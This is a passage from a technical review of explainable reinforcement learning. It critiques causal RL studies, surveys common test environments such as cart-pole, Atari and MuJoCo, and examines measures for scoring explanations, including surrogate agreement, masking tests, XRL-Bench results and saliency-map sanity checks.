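He and colleagues overstate the transfer result when they take it as confirmation that the representation captures causal mechanisms. As they describe the method, the representation stays the same from one update to the next, so the agent cannot use it to tell whether the block in front of it is heavy or light. The representation may have helped because it came from recordings of a skilled agent, or because the extra inputs changed how the network learned. Comparing the agent with one given an arbitrary list of numbers instead would have helped separate these possibilities.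 Counting the protocols with equal or better scores also does not show how large the differences were.

The paper suggests that CausalCF could explain an action by predicting what the alternatives would lead to, but explicitly leaves generating and evaluating explanations out of scope. The robustness results can't replace such an evaluation. He and colleagues propose that people could trust a decision if the predicted outcomes match an expert's knowledge. But the network that makes these predictions doesn't choose the robot's movements. As with action influence models, its predictions can be right about the environment without showing why the agent acted.

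### Environments with a known causal graph

Researchers need to know the true causes in an environment to check a causal explanation of it. Deng and colleagues criticize most test environments for hiding these causes inside game simulators or physics engines. CausalWorld partly solves this problem by letting experimenters change a block's mass and observe the result. However, a physics engine still calculates that result, and there is no complete causal graph to compare with a learned one.

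Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, built environments based on causal graphs chosen in advance. In their "chemistry" environment, several objects stay in place and change colour. The user draws a graph or lets the computer generate one. An arrow from object 1 to object 2 means that changing the colour of object 1 can change that of object 2, with probabilities given in a table. In their "physics" environment, heavy blocks can push lighter ones, and the user decides whether a block's colour indicates its weight.

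These environments let researchers make a problem harder in small steps. In the physics environment, the best type of model scored over 90 out of 100 when it predicted ten steps ahead with three blocks, but only 50 with five blocks. In the chemistry environment, chains of causes were harder to learn than graphs in which each object affects at most one other.

Ke and colleagues also tested whether models that predict well help an agent act well. In the physics environment, most models had fairly good prediction scores, but agents that used them to arrange blocks did only slightly better than random, especially with more blocks. Neither prediction scores nor task performance directly measures whether the learned causes match the true graph, because many deep RL methods never produce an explicit graph.

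Alchemy (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) is a video game whose causal rules change with every episode. The player dips stones into potions, which change the stones' size, colour, shape and value. An episode has ten one-minute trials, each with three stones and 12 potions. The rules stay the same throughout the episode, so a good player experiments early and uses the results later. There are 167,424 possible sets of rules, but some regularities hold in all of them, such as the red and green potions having opposite effects.

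The researchers know how the game generates its rules, so they could write a near-perfect player that tracks which rules are still possible.

| Player | Average score per episode |
|---|---|
| Near-perfect player | 284 |
| VMPO, the better of two deep RL agents | 156 |
| Simple player that uses potions at random | 146 |
| IMPALA, the other deep RL agent | 140 |

VMPO did no better in a simplified version without 3D graphics or hand movements, so its problem wasn't seeing the stones or handling them. To find out what it was doing, the researchers wrote two artificial players that were identical except that one knew that potions come in opposite pairs. The player without this knowledge predicted VMPO's actions better. When the researchers told VMPO which rules were still possible, its score rose sharply and the player with the knowledge became the better predictor. This shows that the test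 can detect an agent that does use the pairs.

The Alchemy study comes closer to testing an explanation than most work in causal RL. Its claim that the agent ignores the pairs describes how the agent plays, and the researchers checked that claim against an alternative. They could do this because they knew the game's rules and had a specific claim to test. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later reported significant improvements over the low scores on the simplified version, using an agent that plans ahead with a model of the game.

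### The 2025 test suite

The cart-pole experiment with the eight hints is part of a suite of 11 environments and four algorithms in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*. The survey reports five studies, and the table compares each causal method's result with that of the alternative.

| What the study tests | Tasks | Causal method | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading inputs | Three versions of cart-pole | CausalPPO: 347 to 500 points | Ordinary agent: 14 to 23 points |
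| A hidden condition that lasts for one episode | Two 12-step choice tasks, a 4 × 4 grid and blackjack | CAE-PPO: 98.7% success | Ordinary agent: 74.7% |
| Recorded decisions with a hidden influence | Single decisions about doses, prices and advertising | PACE: average reward 0.71 | Policy without the extra clue: 0.43 |
| A changed appearance | Car racing and a pendulum, from images | After retraining: −13 and −1,101 | Before retraining: −43 and −1,227 |
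| Explanation | Cart-pole and Lunar Lander | ExplainableSCM: variance 0.013 | Random scores: 0.075 |

The first three comparisons favour the causal methods by design. The researchers remove the misleading inputs in advance, so CausalPPO doesn't have to discover them and is just an ordinary agent playing ordinary cart-pole. With a heavier pole, it scored 346 in training, compared with 490 for the agent that could use the hints. CAE-PPO is trained with the correct answers to infer the hidden condition from the history of the episode, while the ordinary agent has no memory and never sees those answers. PACE receives a clue that the other policy doesn't get about the hidden influence, such as a patient's sensitivity to a drug. These studies show that the additional information is valuable, but not that an agent could find it unaided.

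The explanation study uses none of the 11 new environments. ExplainableSCM learns to predict the next state s′ from the current state and action. It then scores the importance of each input sᵢ by how much a small change in it would alter the prediction:

importance of sᵢ = average of |∂s′ / ∂sᵢ|

The policy doesn't appear in this formula, so the scores describe the environment and not the agent's choices. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* says of causal explanations in general that they "faithfully reflect agent reasoning", but none of the study's three measures tests this:

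- **Agreement with physics.** The pole's angle came out as the most important input in cart-pole, and horizontal position in Lunar Lander. The researchers consider this correct because it matches what they know about the tasks. But a craft's next position always depends heavily on its present one, so a high score doesn't show that the agent relied on it to land.
- **Stability.** The scores varied less between similar states than random scores did, by 96% in cart-pole and 68% in Lunar Lander. An explanation that always gave the same answer would have no variance at all and would beat both.
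- **Prediction.** The correlation between predicted and actual next states was 0.9997 in cart-pole and 0.994 in Lunar Lander. This is useful for asking what another action would do next. But a cart hardly moves in a fiftieth of a second, so even a model that predicted no movement would do well on its position. One-step accuracy also doesn't guarantee good predictions over a whole landing, because errors can build up.

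The study didn't ask people whether the explanations helped them, or change the agent's inputs to see whether the important ones affected its actions.

Most of the suite's tasks are also much smaller than CausalWorld's. In these tasks, agents make single decisions, cross a grid of 16 squares or balance a pole. The pole-balancing agents trained for 50,000 time steps, compared with 7 million for CausalCF. The survey says that the field lacks standard benchmarks and that learning accurate causal models from images remains difficult. Car racing is the suite's most demanding task, but the researchers used it to test adaptation, not explanation. Even after retraining, the car scored −13 on average, while a car that completes the track scores around 900.

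## Which environments do the studies use, and why?

Researchers also test most non-causal XRL methods on small tasks. Cart-pole, Lunar Lander, grid worlds and Atari games recur throughout the field. These environments all have 2D graphics, but they vary enormously in size, and a 2D task can still be difficult.

### The common test beds

In a grid world, the agent moves from square to square. A standard example is Taxi, in which the agent picks up a passenger at one of four places on a 5 × 5 grid and takes them to another. In Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot seen from the side crosses uneven ground. Agents that play Atari games usually take the screen image as input. For more complex robots, researchers use physics engines such as MuJoCo, which calculate how jointed bodies move and collide. Standard MuJoCo robots include the Half Cheetah, which runs on two legs, and the Humanoid, which has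 a torso, arms and legs.

The table gives typical sizes for the standard versions. A continuous action is a number within a range, such as the force to apply at a joint.

| Environment | What the agent receives | Actions | Longest episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | One of 500 states | 6 | 200 steps |
| Cart-pole | 4 numbers | 2 | 500 steps |
| Lunar Lander | 8 numbers | 4 | 1,000 steps |
| Bipedal Walker | 24 numbers | 4 continuous | 1,600 steps |
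| Atari games | 210 × 160 colour pixels | Up to 18 | 108,000 frames |
| Half Cheetah | 17 numbers | 6 continuous | 1,000 steps |
| Humanoid | 348 numbers | 17 continuous | 1,000 steps |

Taxi has 500 states because the taxi can be on any of 25 squares, the passenger can be at one of four places or in the taxi, and there are four destinations. Its policy would fit on a few printed pages. The walker's 24 numbers include ten distance readings of the ground ahead, which Madumal and colleagues apparently left out when they counted 14. Atari agents usually repeat each action for four frames, so half an hour of play, or 108,000 frames, contains 27,000 decisions. Many episodes end much earlier, for example when the pole falls over in CartPole.

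### Gym, Gymnasium and Roboschool

*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) describes Gym, a common interface to many environments. One command starts an episode and returns the first observation. Another sends an action to the environment and returns the next observation, the reward and a signal that shows whether the episode is over. Because all environments use the same commands, researchers can try an algorithm on a new task without rewriting much of their code.

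Gym's first release already included tasks of widely varying difficulty, from small control tasks and Atari games to simulated 3D robots and Go on a full-sized board. Readers therefore can't infer much about how hard a study's task was just from its use of Gym.

Hundreds of environment libraries followed, according to *PyFlyt* (2023), which presents a set of drone simulations. Gym's volunteer developers later moved to a successor, Gymnasium, which *Gymnasium* (2024) describes as the updated and maintained version. Gymnasium better supports distinguishing an episode that ends by itself, as when the lander crashes, from one that runs out of time. This matters for Q-values because a lander that runs out of time in mid-air could still have earned rewards, while a crashed one could not.

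The same interface now also supports much harder tasks. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects more than sixty tasks for testing whether agents can cope with disturbances. It describes Lunar Lander's family of tasks as relatively simple. Tasks at the complex end use a robotic hand with 24 independent movements and 92 touch sensors, or a humanoid robot with two such hands.

Roboschool does not seem to have been common in XRL, although it is sometimes listed with Gym and Atari as a common test bed. OpenAI built it as a set of Gym environments for simulated robots, using the free physics engine Bullet. Eight of them replaced tasks that had required MuJoCo, for which many users needed a paid licence. Amazon describes Roboschool as showing, in 3D, multi-jointed bodies that touch each other and their surroundings. OpenAI retired Roboschool in September 2019 and recommended PyBullet,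 which is also based on Bullet.

### How many studies use simple tasks?

*Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) reviews 189 peer-reviewed studies, nearly all published between 2017 and mid-2022. It leaves out work on several interacting agents and studies in which explainability was only a by-product. Its appendix has 187 rows showing the environments used, whether there was a user study, and whether the code is open.

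Any count depends on what qualifies as simple. The figures below include these tasks:

- grid worlds and similar toy tasks
- classic control tasks, such as cart-pole
- Lunar Lander, Bipedal Walker and Car Racing, which share a two-dimensional physics engine
- Atari and other 2D video games

Simple tasks here exclude chess, Go, driving simulators, 3D worlds, robots and real-world data. By this rule, 83 rows (44%) contain only simple tasks, and 114 (61%) contain at least one. A few borderline cases could shift either number slightly. The claim that most studies use simple 2D tasks is therefore true only in the sense that most include at least one.

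If Atari and similar arcade games are not counted as simple, the number of rows with only simple tasks falls from 83 to about 43 (23%). Counting simulated highway driving as simple would add about seven rows to the 83. This would be reasonable because many such simulators show a few cars from above.

The next table counts individual environments. A study that used several appears in several lines.

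| Environment | Rows (of 187) |
|---|---|
| Atari games | 46 |
| Driving and traffic | 37 |
| Grid worlds | 31 to 37 |
| Cart-pole, including variants | 23 |
| Lunar Lander | 20 |
| Mountain car | 18 |
| Robots simulated in MuJoCo or PyBullet | 11 |
| Healthcare | 9 |
| Bipedal Walker | 4 |
| StarCraft II | 4 |
| Roboschool | 0 |

Driving and traffic are the largest group of environments beyond the simple tasks. They range from highway simulators to recordings of real driving, and include five studies of traffic lights. Other studies explain agents that dock ships, control power systems, manage investments or, in one case, cook and serve hot dogs with two robot arms.

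The count of zero for Roboschool could be slightly too low, because two of the rows with simulated robots list a hopping robot without naming the simulator. Roboschool is also absent from the summary table of Heuillet and colleagues. Of that table's 15 rows, six contain only grid worlds, simple 2D games or Lunar Lander, four involve robots that grasp or push objects, and two involve StarCraft II.

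Hickling, Zenati and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications*, sorted 59 papers by application:

| Application | Papers |
|---|---|
| Video games | 27 |
| Vehicle guidance | 16 |
| Control systems, such as traffic lights | 7 |
| Robot arms | 6 |
| Communication networks | 2 |
| Medicine | 1 |

Video games are the most common type of environment, but fewer than half of the papers use them. They include StarCraft II and the 3D shooter Doom, so not all of them are simple 2D tasks.

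Wells and Bednarz (2021) were more critical in a smaller, earlier review, *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*. Of the 25 papers they examined, 16 used video games, 5 grid worlds and 4 robotics, with some overlap. They considered all 25 to be effectively "toy" examples, meaning that the researchers had deliberately limited the problem, which can be true of a robot or a computer network as well as a grid. Only six papers tested their method on more than one example, and each of these stayed within one type of application.

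These reviews share many studies, so their numbers should not be added together. Their coverage also ends in 2022. Tests of TalkToAgent (2025) and CausalXRL (2026) still used small tasks, but these examples can't show whether the share of simple tasks has changed.

### What makes a task simple?

"Simple 2D" covers at least five separate properties: a two-dimensional world, few inputs, short episodes, few actions and full information. Cart-pole has all five, but other tasks have only some of them.

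| Task | Flat world | Few inputs | Short episodes | Few actions | Everything visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Half Cheetah | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* (Atari) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| StarCraft II, full game | Mostly | No | No | No | No |

The display is the least important of these. A 3D picture of Lunar Lander would leave the task unchanged if the craft still moved in a plane and the agent received the same eight numbers. Viewers see the Half Cheetah in 3D, for example, but it can move only forwards, backwards, up and down. Letting the lander move and turn in all three dimensions would change the task, because the agent would need additional numbers for position, speed and rotation.

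The number of inputs depends on how researchers present the task. An Atari screen has 33,600 pixels, but the console's working memory is only 128 bytes, and Gym lets agents use either. VIPER's tree for Pong did not use the screen. A game's name can therefore make an experiment sound harder than it was. The reduced version of StarCraft II that Madumal and colleagues used had about as many inputs as Lunar Lander and the same number of actions.

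Long episodes make it harder to explain which decisions led to an outcome. *Montezuma's Revenge*, which appears in three of the 187 rows, is a two-dimensional game with few actions, but the player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. The game shows only one room at a time, so an agent may need to remember what it has seen elsewhere. An explanation then has to cover the agent's memory as well as the current screen.

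The number of actions affects explanations that compare the chosen action with its alternatives. If a user asks why the lander did not do something else, there are only three other actions to consider. A chess player often has dozens. A robot with continuous actions has infinitely many, so somebody has to decide which ones to compare.

Chess has four of the five properties. The board is two-dimensional and has only 64 squares, both players can see all of it, and most games last fewer than a hundred moves by each player. But chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, and nobody knows a short set of rules for playing it well. In cart-pole, a decision tree with three nodes is enough to balance the pole. The complexity of a good policy may therefore matter more for research on explanation than any of the five properties, because it limits how short an accurate explanation can be.

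### Why do researchers choose small tasks?

The best-documented reason for choosing an environment is that it saves computing power, time or money. Hickling and colleagues note that video games need little computing power and can run faster than real time. The score provides a ready-made reward, the rules set clear limits, and researchers can often adjust the difficulty. OpenAI built Roboschool partly because many Gym users said MuJoCo's licence was a problem. DeepMind removed that obstacle by making MuJoCo free in 2021. Training time still matters, especially for simulated robots such as CausalCF's.

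Another reason is that researchers can check an explanation more easily if they know the right answer. Several studies described earlier depended on this, including the first tests of reward decomposition and of Moore machines. This reason doesn't explain why Atari games are popular, though, because the best policy for them is usually unknown.

Simple rules should also make it easier to recruit people for user studies. Most people can understand Pac-Man after watching it for a minute, whereas a study of treatment recommendations might need doctors. This reason is mostly an inference, but Bekkemoen's appendix gives it some support. It marks 42 of the 187 rows as having a user study. The share is about 30% among the 83 rows with only simple tasks and about 16% among the others. But the difference could have other causes. For example, researchers who work on ship docking or power systems may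 be more interested in the application than in how people respond to explanations.

Gym's designers wanted results to be comparable, so they gave every environment a version number to keep a change in the task from going unnoticed when scores were compared. In XRL, shared software has not led to much comparison. Pac-Man was the only game to appear in more than one of the 16 video game papers that Wells and Bednarz reviewed. The 46 Atari rows in Bekkemoen's appendix also cover many different games, so two studies that both use Atari may have no task in common.

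Open code could make an environment easier to reuse, since researchers could build on the earlier agent and explanation method. Wells and Bednarz found that only 4 of the 25 papers in their review linked to code, and they suspect that some researchers saw little use in sharing code for toy examples. In Bekkemoen's larger collection, 62 entries (33%) have open code. The share is about 40% for studies with only simple tasks and 28% for the rest, the opposite of what one would expect if toy examples discouraged sharing. These figures don't show that researchers choose simple tasks because code is available.

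Finally, some methods only work if the task has a suitable form. Few researchers give this as their reason for choosing an environment, but it follows from how the methods work:

- Decision trees and Shapley values are easiest to read when every input has a name, such as "falling speed". A single pixel has no such meaning.
- Action influence models need a finite set of actions and a hand-drawn graph.
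- Reward decomposition needs a reward that splits into meaningful parts. The lander's reward does. Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version of the task from Gymnasium's maintainers, returns it as four numbers: one for landing or crashing, one for shaping, and one each for the main and side engines. If the only reward is for winning a game of chess, there is nothing to split.

The number of inputs can also make a method impractical. Exact Shapley values require 256 combinations of inputs for Lunar Lander, about 16.8 million for Bipedal Walker and more than 10¹⁰⁴ for the Humanoid.

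Wells and Bednarz believe that most of the researchers they reviewed kept their examples small to avoid this kind of explosion. They cite a method by Hayes and Shah that answers questions such as "When do you do this?" from a model of the agent's states and actions. Hayes and Shah suggested limiting the number of states and actions for the method to be effective. Human effort can also limit the size of an environment. In one study, people played the game Frogger and explained each action aloud so that a language system could learn to produce similar explanations. Wells and Bednarz note that collecting such comments would be arduous for a larger game.

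If researchers used cart-pole only because it takes little computing power, their method might work just as well on a larger task, and someone with more computing power could find out. But if they used it because the method needs four named inputs and two actions, more computing power may not help. Readers often can't tell from a published result which reason applied. Bekkemoen asks researchers to state what their method is for, who should use it and which questions it answers, since a method tested on a toy task may be intended for something else.

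### Would standard benchmarks help?

Milani and colleagues argue that explainable reinforcement learning needs standard benchmarks, because studies use everything from toy control tasks to real healthcare data and are difficult to compare. They propose two types of benchmark.

A type-based benchmark compares methods that produce the same kind of explanation, such as decision trees, using the same environments and measures for each. Where possible, the researchers should know the right answer. Milani and colleagues suggest that at least the simple environments, such as cart-pole, should have a best policy that a decision tree can represent. If a method then returns a poor tree, the problem lies in the method. On a task that no small tree can perform well, a poor result could be due to either the method or the limits of small trees.

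An objective-based benchmark sets a task and allows any kind of explanation. It could compare a saliency map with a decision tree or a written summary, for example by how well each helps people understand the agent and predict its actions. Such a comparison is closer to what a user needs, but a low score would not show which part of an explanation failed.

Milani and colleagues want people to help evaluate both types. In 2022, they knew of only one benchmark with a principled way of involving people, a competition in the game Minecraft. It tested how agents learn goals that are hard to write down as a reward, not how well people could understand the agents. XRL-Bench, a later benchmark, standardises environments and automatic scores for one family of explanations.

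A possible objection to a standard easy task is that it could keep researchers focused on easy problems. If every new tree method has to report results on cart-pole, researchers will spend time improving those results, although a tree with three nodes is already enough. Once most methods score close to the maximum, the results no longer separate good methods from mediocre ones. They also don't show how well a method would do on tasks with hidden information, long delays or hundreds of inputs.

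Letting researchers choose their own environments has a similar problem. Gu and colleagues criticise research on robust agents for testing in one-off environments that may be narrow or fitted too closely to the new method. A shared set of tasks makes it harder to fit the environment to the method, but researchers can still adjust the method until it does well on those tasks. Brockman and colleagues raised this concern about Gym in 2016. In supervised learning, organisers can keep test answers secret, but RL has no equally simple equivalent, and running everyone's code on unseen environments would take a lot of computation. Brockman and colleagues instead asked users to publish their code and describe their settings so that others could judge whether an algorithm was tuned to the task.

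The objection is strongest against a benchmark made up only of easy tasks, and Milani and colleagues don't propose one. Cart-pole is a useful first check, because a method that can't find a three-node tree there is unlikely to find a good tree for anything harder. The benchmark could then move to harder tasks by adding inputs, hiding information or delaying the reward, one change at a time, while keeping the same measures. CausalWorld and the block environments of Ke and colleagues already allow some changes of this kind.

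## How is an explanation scored without asking people?

A benchmark needs measures as well as tasks. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels at which researchers can evaluate explanations.

| Level | Who takes part | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts | The real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of explanations |
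| Human-grounded | Lay people | A simplified task | Volunteers predict an agent's next action |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | None | Researchers count the comparisons in a decision tree |

At the third level, researchers calculate a proxy, a number that should correlate with the quality of the explanation. This is cheap and needs no ethical approval, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy. For example, if people can follow small decision trees, researchers can compare tree-building methods by size and accuracy alone. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept proxies when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

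User studies can't entirely replace these calculations, because people may find an explanation convincing even if it is wrong about the agent. A saliency map that highlights the ball in Pong looks sensible whether or not the agent tracks the ball. Researchers have to test the agent itself to check an explanation's fidelity.

### Agreement and return

The simplest measure for a surrogate is the share of states in which it picks the same action as the agent:

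agreement = (1/N) Σ 1[π̂(s) = π(s)]

Here π is the agent's policy, π̂ is the surrogate's, and the sum runs over N recorded states. Each term is 1 if the two policies choose the same action and 0 otherwise.

A surrogate can agree with the agent on almost every step and still rarely match a whole episode. Suppose it matches 99% of actions and its errors are independent of each other. The chance that it matches all 200 steps of an episode is

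0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

For an episode of 1,000 steps, the longest that Lunar Lander allows, the chance of matching every step is about 1 in 23,000. The surrogate would need to agree with the agent on about 99.95% of single steps to have a 90% chance of matching all the steps in a 200-step episode.

In practice, errors are often not independent, because a small tree tends to fail repeatedly in the same kind of situation. If the surrogate made all 20 of its errors in one episode out of ten, it would still match 99% of steps and 90% of complete episodes. But the episode with the errors might be the emergency that a user most needs to understand.

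Researchers can also let the surrogate control the environment and compare its results with the agent's:

return gap = J(π) − J(π̂)

J is the average return of an episode, so it reflects how much each mistake reduces the return. In the corridor example of Bastani and colleagues, a policy that agreed with the best policy almost everywhere received no reward.

But a small return gap doesn't establish fidelity. At the first junction in the road-sign example, both roads lead to the same return, so a surrogate that turned left there would have no return gap even though the car always turns right. The return gap shows whether the surrogate could replace the agent, but we need agreement to tell whether it describes the agent.

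### Removing features and adding noise

A saliency map or a list of Shapley values doesn't choose actions, so researchers can't compare it with the agent directly. Instead, they remove the features with the highest importance scores and count how often the agent's action changes:

change(k) = (1/N) Σ 1[π(s₋ₖ) ≠ π(s)]

Here s₋ₖ is the state s without its k highest-ranked features. If the ranking is right, removing these features should change the action often, and removing the lowest-ranked features should change it rarely.

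Another measure is stability, which concerns whether nearly identical states get similar explanations. Let e be the importance scores for a state s, and e′ the scores for a slightly altered state s′:

instability = max ‖(e − e′) / e‖ / ‖(s − s′) / s‖

The double bars give the overall size of a list of numbers, and the maximum is over the altered states. If the inputs change by 1% and the scores by 5%, the ratio is 5. Lower values count as better, but sometimes the explanation should change, for instance if the lander drifts in one state and fires its main engine in an almost identical one.

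### XRL-Bench

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) combines measures of this kind in one software package with six environments. In four of them, the agent receives a list of numbers: 4 in cart-pole, 8 in Lunar Lander, 12 in Flappy Bird, and 520 in Dunk City Dynasty, an online basketball game made by the researchers' employer, NetEase. In the other two, Breakout and Pong, the agent receives the screen image.

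The benchmark compares seven methods that score the importance of inputs. Two are SARFA and the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP use the network's internal calculations to approximate Shapley values. Integrated Gradients moves the inputs gradually from a baseline to their actual values and adds up how strongly the output responds to each input. TabularLIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs around one state. TabularSHAP, the researchers' own method, trains a set of decision trees to imitate the agent and calculates Shapley values for the trees. TabularLIME and TabularSHAP work only with lists of numbers.

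Two of the five measures use masking, which sets the highest- or lowest-ranked inputs to zero, and record how often the action stays the same. Two others add a little random noise to those inputs and record how much the agent's output changes. These four scores summarise the results for all values of k. The fifth measure is the instability ratio. The table gives the results for Lunar Lander.

| Method | Same action, top inputs masked (lower is better) | Same action, bottom inputs masked (higher is better) | Output change, noise on top inputs (higher is better) | Output change, noise on bottom inputs (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
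|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 | 0.693 | 5.26 | 4.90 | 2.65 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.188 | 0.663 | 5.99 | 4.32 | 2.62 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.203 | 0.614 | 5.96 | 4.32 | 3.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.203 | 0.618 | 5.93 | 4.38 | 2.80 |
| TabularLIME | 0.323 | 0.472 | 6.18 | 3.76 | 2.87 |
| Blurring | 0.382 | 0.353 | 4.85 | 5.53 | 4.88 |
| SARFA | 0.388 | 0.363 | 4.95 | 5.17 | 6.41 |

The best method depends on the measure. TabularSHAP ranks first on both masking measures and fifth on both noise measures, while TabularLIME ranks fifth on masking and first on noise. Across the four environments that use lists of numbers, TabularSHAP scored best in seven of eight masking comparisons but only one of eight noise comparisons. DeepSHAP was the most stable method in three of the six environments.

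Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's average noise results to the noise measures, which they say lack a solid theoretical basis. But masking has a similar weakness, because it sets inputs to zero, which is not a neutral value. In Lunar Lander, a horizontal position of zero means that the craft is directly above the pad, and a vertical speed of zero means that it isn't falling, so masking these inputs gives the agent false information.

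On average, a random ranking would get the same result for top and bottom inputs. Blurring and SARFA did slightly worse than that on Lunar Lander, on both masking and noise. In Flappy Bird, every method except TabularSHAP did worse than random on masking. The scoring put blurring and SARFA at some disadvantage, because Xiong and colleagues ranked inputs both by score and by absolute score, and kept the better result. This gave methods that produce negative scores two different rankings, but blurring and SARFA produce only positive scores, so their two rankings were identical.

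In Pong, masking the least important pixels left the agent's action unchanged at most 17% of the time. The agent has six actions, so picking one at random would also match the original action 17% of the time. Its actions on a partly masked screen therefore seem almost unrelated to its normal play, so we can learn little about this agent from the masking test.

None of the five measures shows whether a method helps a developer. Xiong and colleagues address this with a case from another NetEase game, Naraka: Bladepoint, in which computer-controlled fighters kept repeating a basic attack before using a special move. TabularSHAP attributed this mainly to an input marking the special move as unavailable. The engineers traced the problem to a programming error, and after they fixed it, the fighters learned the proper combination. The case involved experts working on a real task, but it did not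 compare them with engineers working without the explanation.

### Random weights and uncovered pixels

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* tests five methods on agents that play Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states from each game. The researchers replaced the networks' learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting with the output layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so its saliency maps should change considerably. A map that stays the same can't be showing anything the network learned.

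Most of the methods passed, but the blurring method's maps changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer, because its formula adds up the changes in all actions' scores. When they counted only the change for the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the learned weights. Using black circles instead of blurred ones made hardly any difference. These results support the criticism by Puri and colleagues that led to SARFA.

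LIME's maps also stayed similar by one of the three measures. The researchers think this is because LIME divides a given picture into the same patches each time, so the edges between patches remain even if the scores change.

Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that the map is right. The researchers added an insertion test to check this. They covered the whole picture and then uncovered about 1.2% of it at a time, starting with the pixels that the map ranked highest. If the ranking is right, the agent's output for the chosen action should rise quickly. The score is the area under the curve of this output, so higher is better.

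The results depended heavily on what was used to cover the picture. The table shows this for occlusion sensitivity, which makes a map by covering small patches and recording how much the Q-value drops. The scores are insertion scores for Pac-Man, measured on Q-values.

| How the map was made | Test picture covered in black | Test picture covered in random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
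| Grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random ranking of pixels | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each kind of map did far better than a random ranking in one test and worse than one in the other. The agent was the same throughout, and the two kinds of map differed only in the colour of the patches. The researchers had even tuned each method to do well on both tests together, trying 4,918 combinations of settings across the five methods.

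It also mattered which output the researchers measured. A Q-value depends both on how good the state is and on how good the action is compared with the alternatives. Subtracting the average over all actions a′ isolates the second part, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a′)

Occlusion sensitivity did best at finding the pixels that affect Q-values, and SARFA at finding those that affect the advantage. None of the inspected SARFA maps for Pac-Man marked the displayed score, while the other methods often did. The score indicates how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move. Marking the score can therefore be correct for Q-values, even if leaving it out is correct for the advantage.

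This may partly explain SARFA's poor results in XRL-Bench. The noise scores of 5 or 6 for Lunar Lander are too large to be differences in probability, so they must be differences in Q-values. A method can therefore score better by finding inputs that raise or lower all Q-values together, which SARFA is designed to ignore. But SARFA also did badly on masking, which counts changes of action, so this can't be the whole explanation.

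### States the agent never meets

All of these tests can put the agent in states it never meets in the game. The network was not trained on half-covered screens, so if its action changes, the cause may be the unfamiliar picture rather than the missing information. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) attribute the problem to editing pixels, which bypasses how the game normally draws its screen. They instead changed the game itself using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which researchers can move objects or alter the score and the game then draws the new screen as usual.

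Atrey and colleagues first surveyed how other researchers used saliency maps. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps to support claims about what an agent was doing, with 46 claims in all. Of these, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 came with any further experiment. In one of the 3, the researchers only made more maps from additional games. Other claims were hard to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend that researchers state which objects the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and which behaviour should result.

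They then tested three such claims on agents for Breakout and Amidar, using three types of saliency map.

**Does the Breakout agent aim at tunnels?** In Breakout, a player can knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it and destroys many more. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, which seems to support the popular idea that agents aim for it. To test this, the researchers shifted the whole wall sideways. If the agent aimed at tunnels in general, the maps should have highlighted the tunnel in its new place too. But the highlighting became weaker when the wall moved left and stronger when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The agent may still aim at tunnels in the places where they usually form, but the maps do not show that it aims at them wherever they appear.

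In Amidar, the player has to cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure, possibly because the agent had memorised a route and used the score to track its progress. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. All four changes affected the agent's total reward, usually because it died early, but the maps hardly changed. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but they gave almost no indication of how much each change would harm the agent's play.

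**Does the Amidar agent watch nearby enemies?** The researchers thought the saliency maps highlighted enemies close to the player more than distant ones. But in 1,000 recorded frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was weak for all five enemies, at most about 0.3 in absolute value. One enemy showed a clear statistical tendency in the expected direction, but it disappeared when the researchers changed the enemies' positions. The correlations were then between −0.06 and 0.04.

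Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but cannot confirm them. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* objects that when a hypothesis fails, the test doesn't show whether the map was wrong about the agent or the observer misread the map. It also notes that such tests take a lot of human effort. Both points are fair, but it still isn't safe to rely on an untested reading of a map.

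Changing the game can also produce unfamiliar states. In one of the Amidar tests, the score started at 3,000 and fell at every step, which never happens in a normal game. The agent may have played badly because this was new to it.

Other researchers have dealt with the problem differently, and each approach has its own cost:

- Averaging over states that the agent really visits, as Beechey and colleagues do, can give credit to features that the agent doesn't use.
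- Gajcin and Dusparic's additional network is used to missing inputs, but it is not the original agent.
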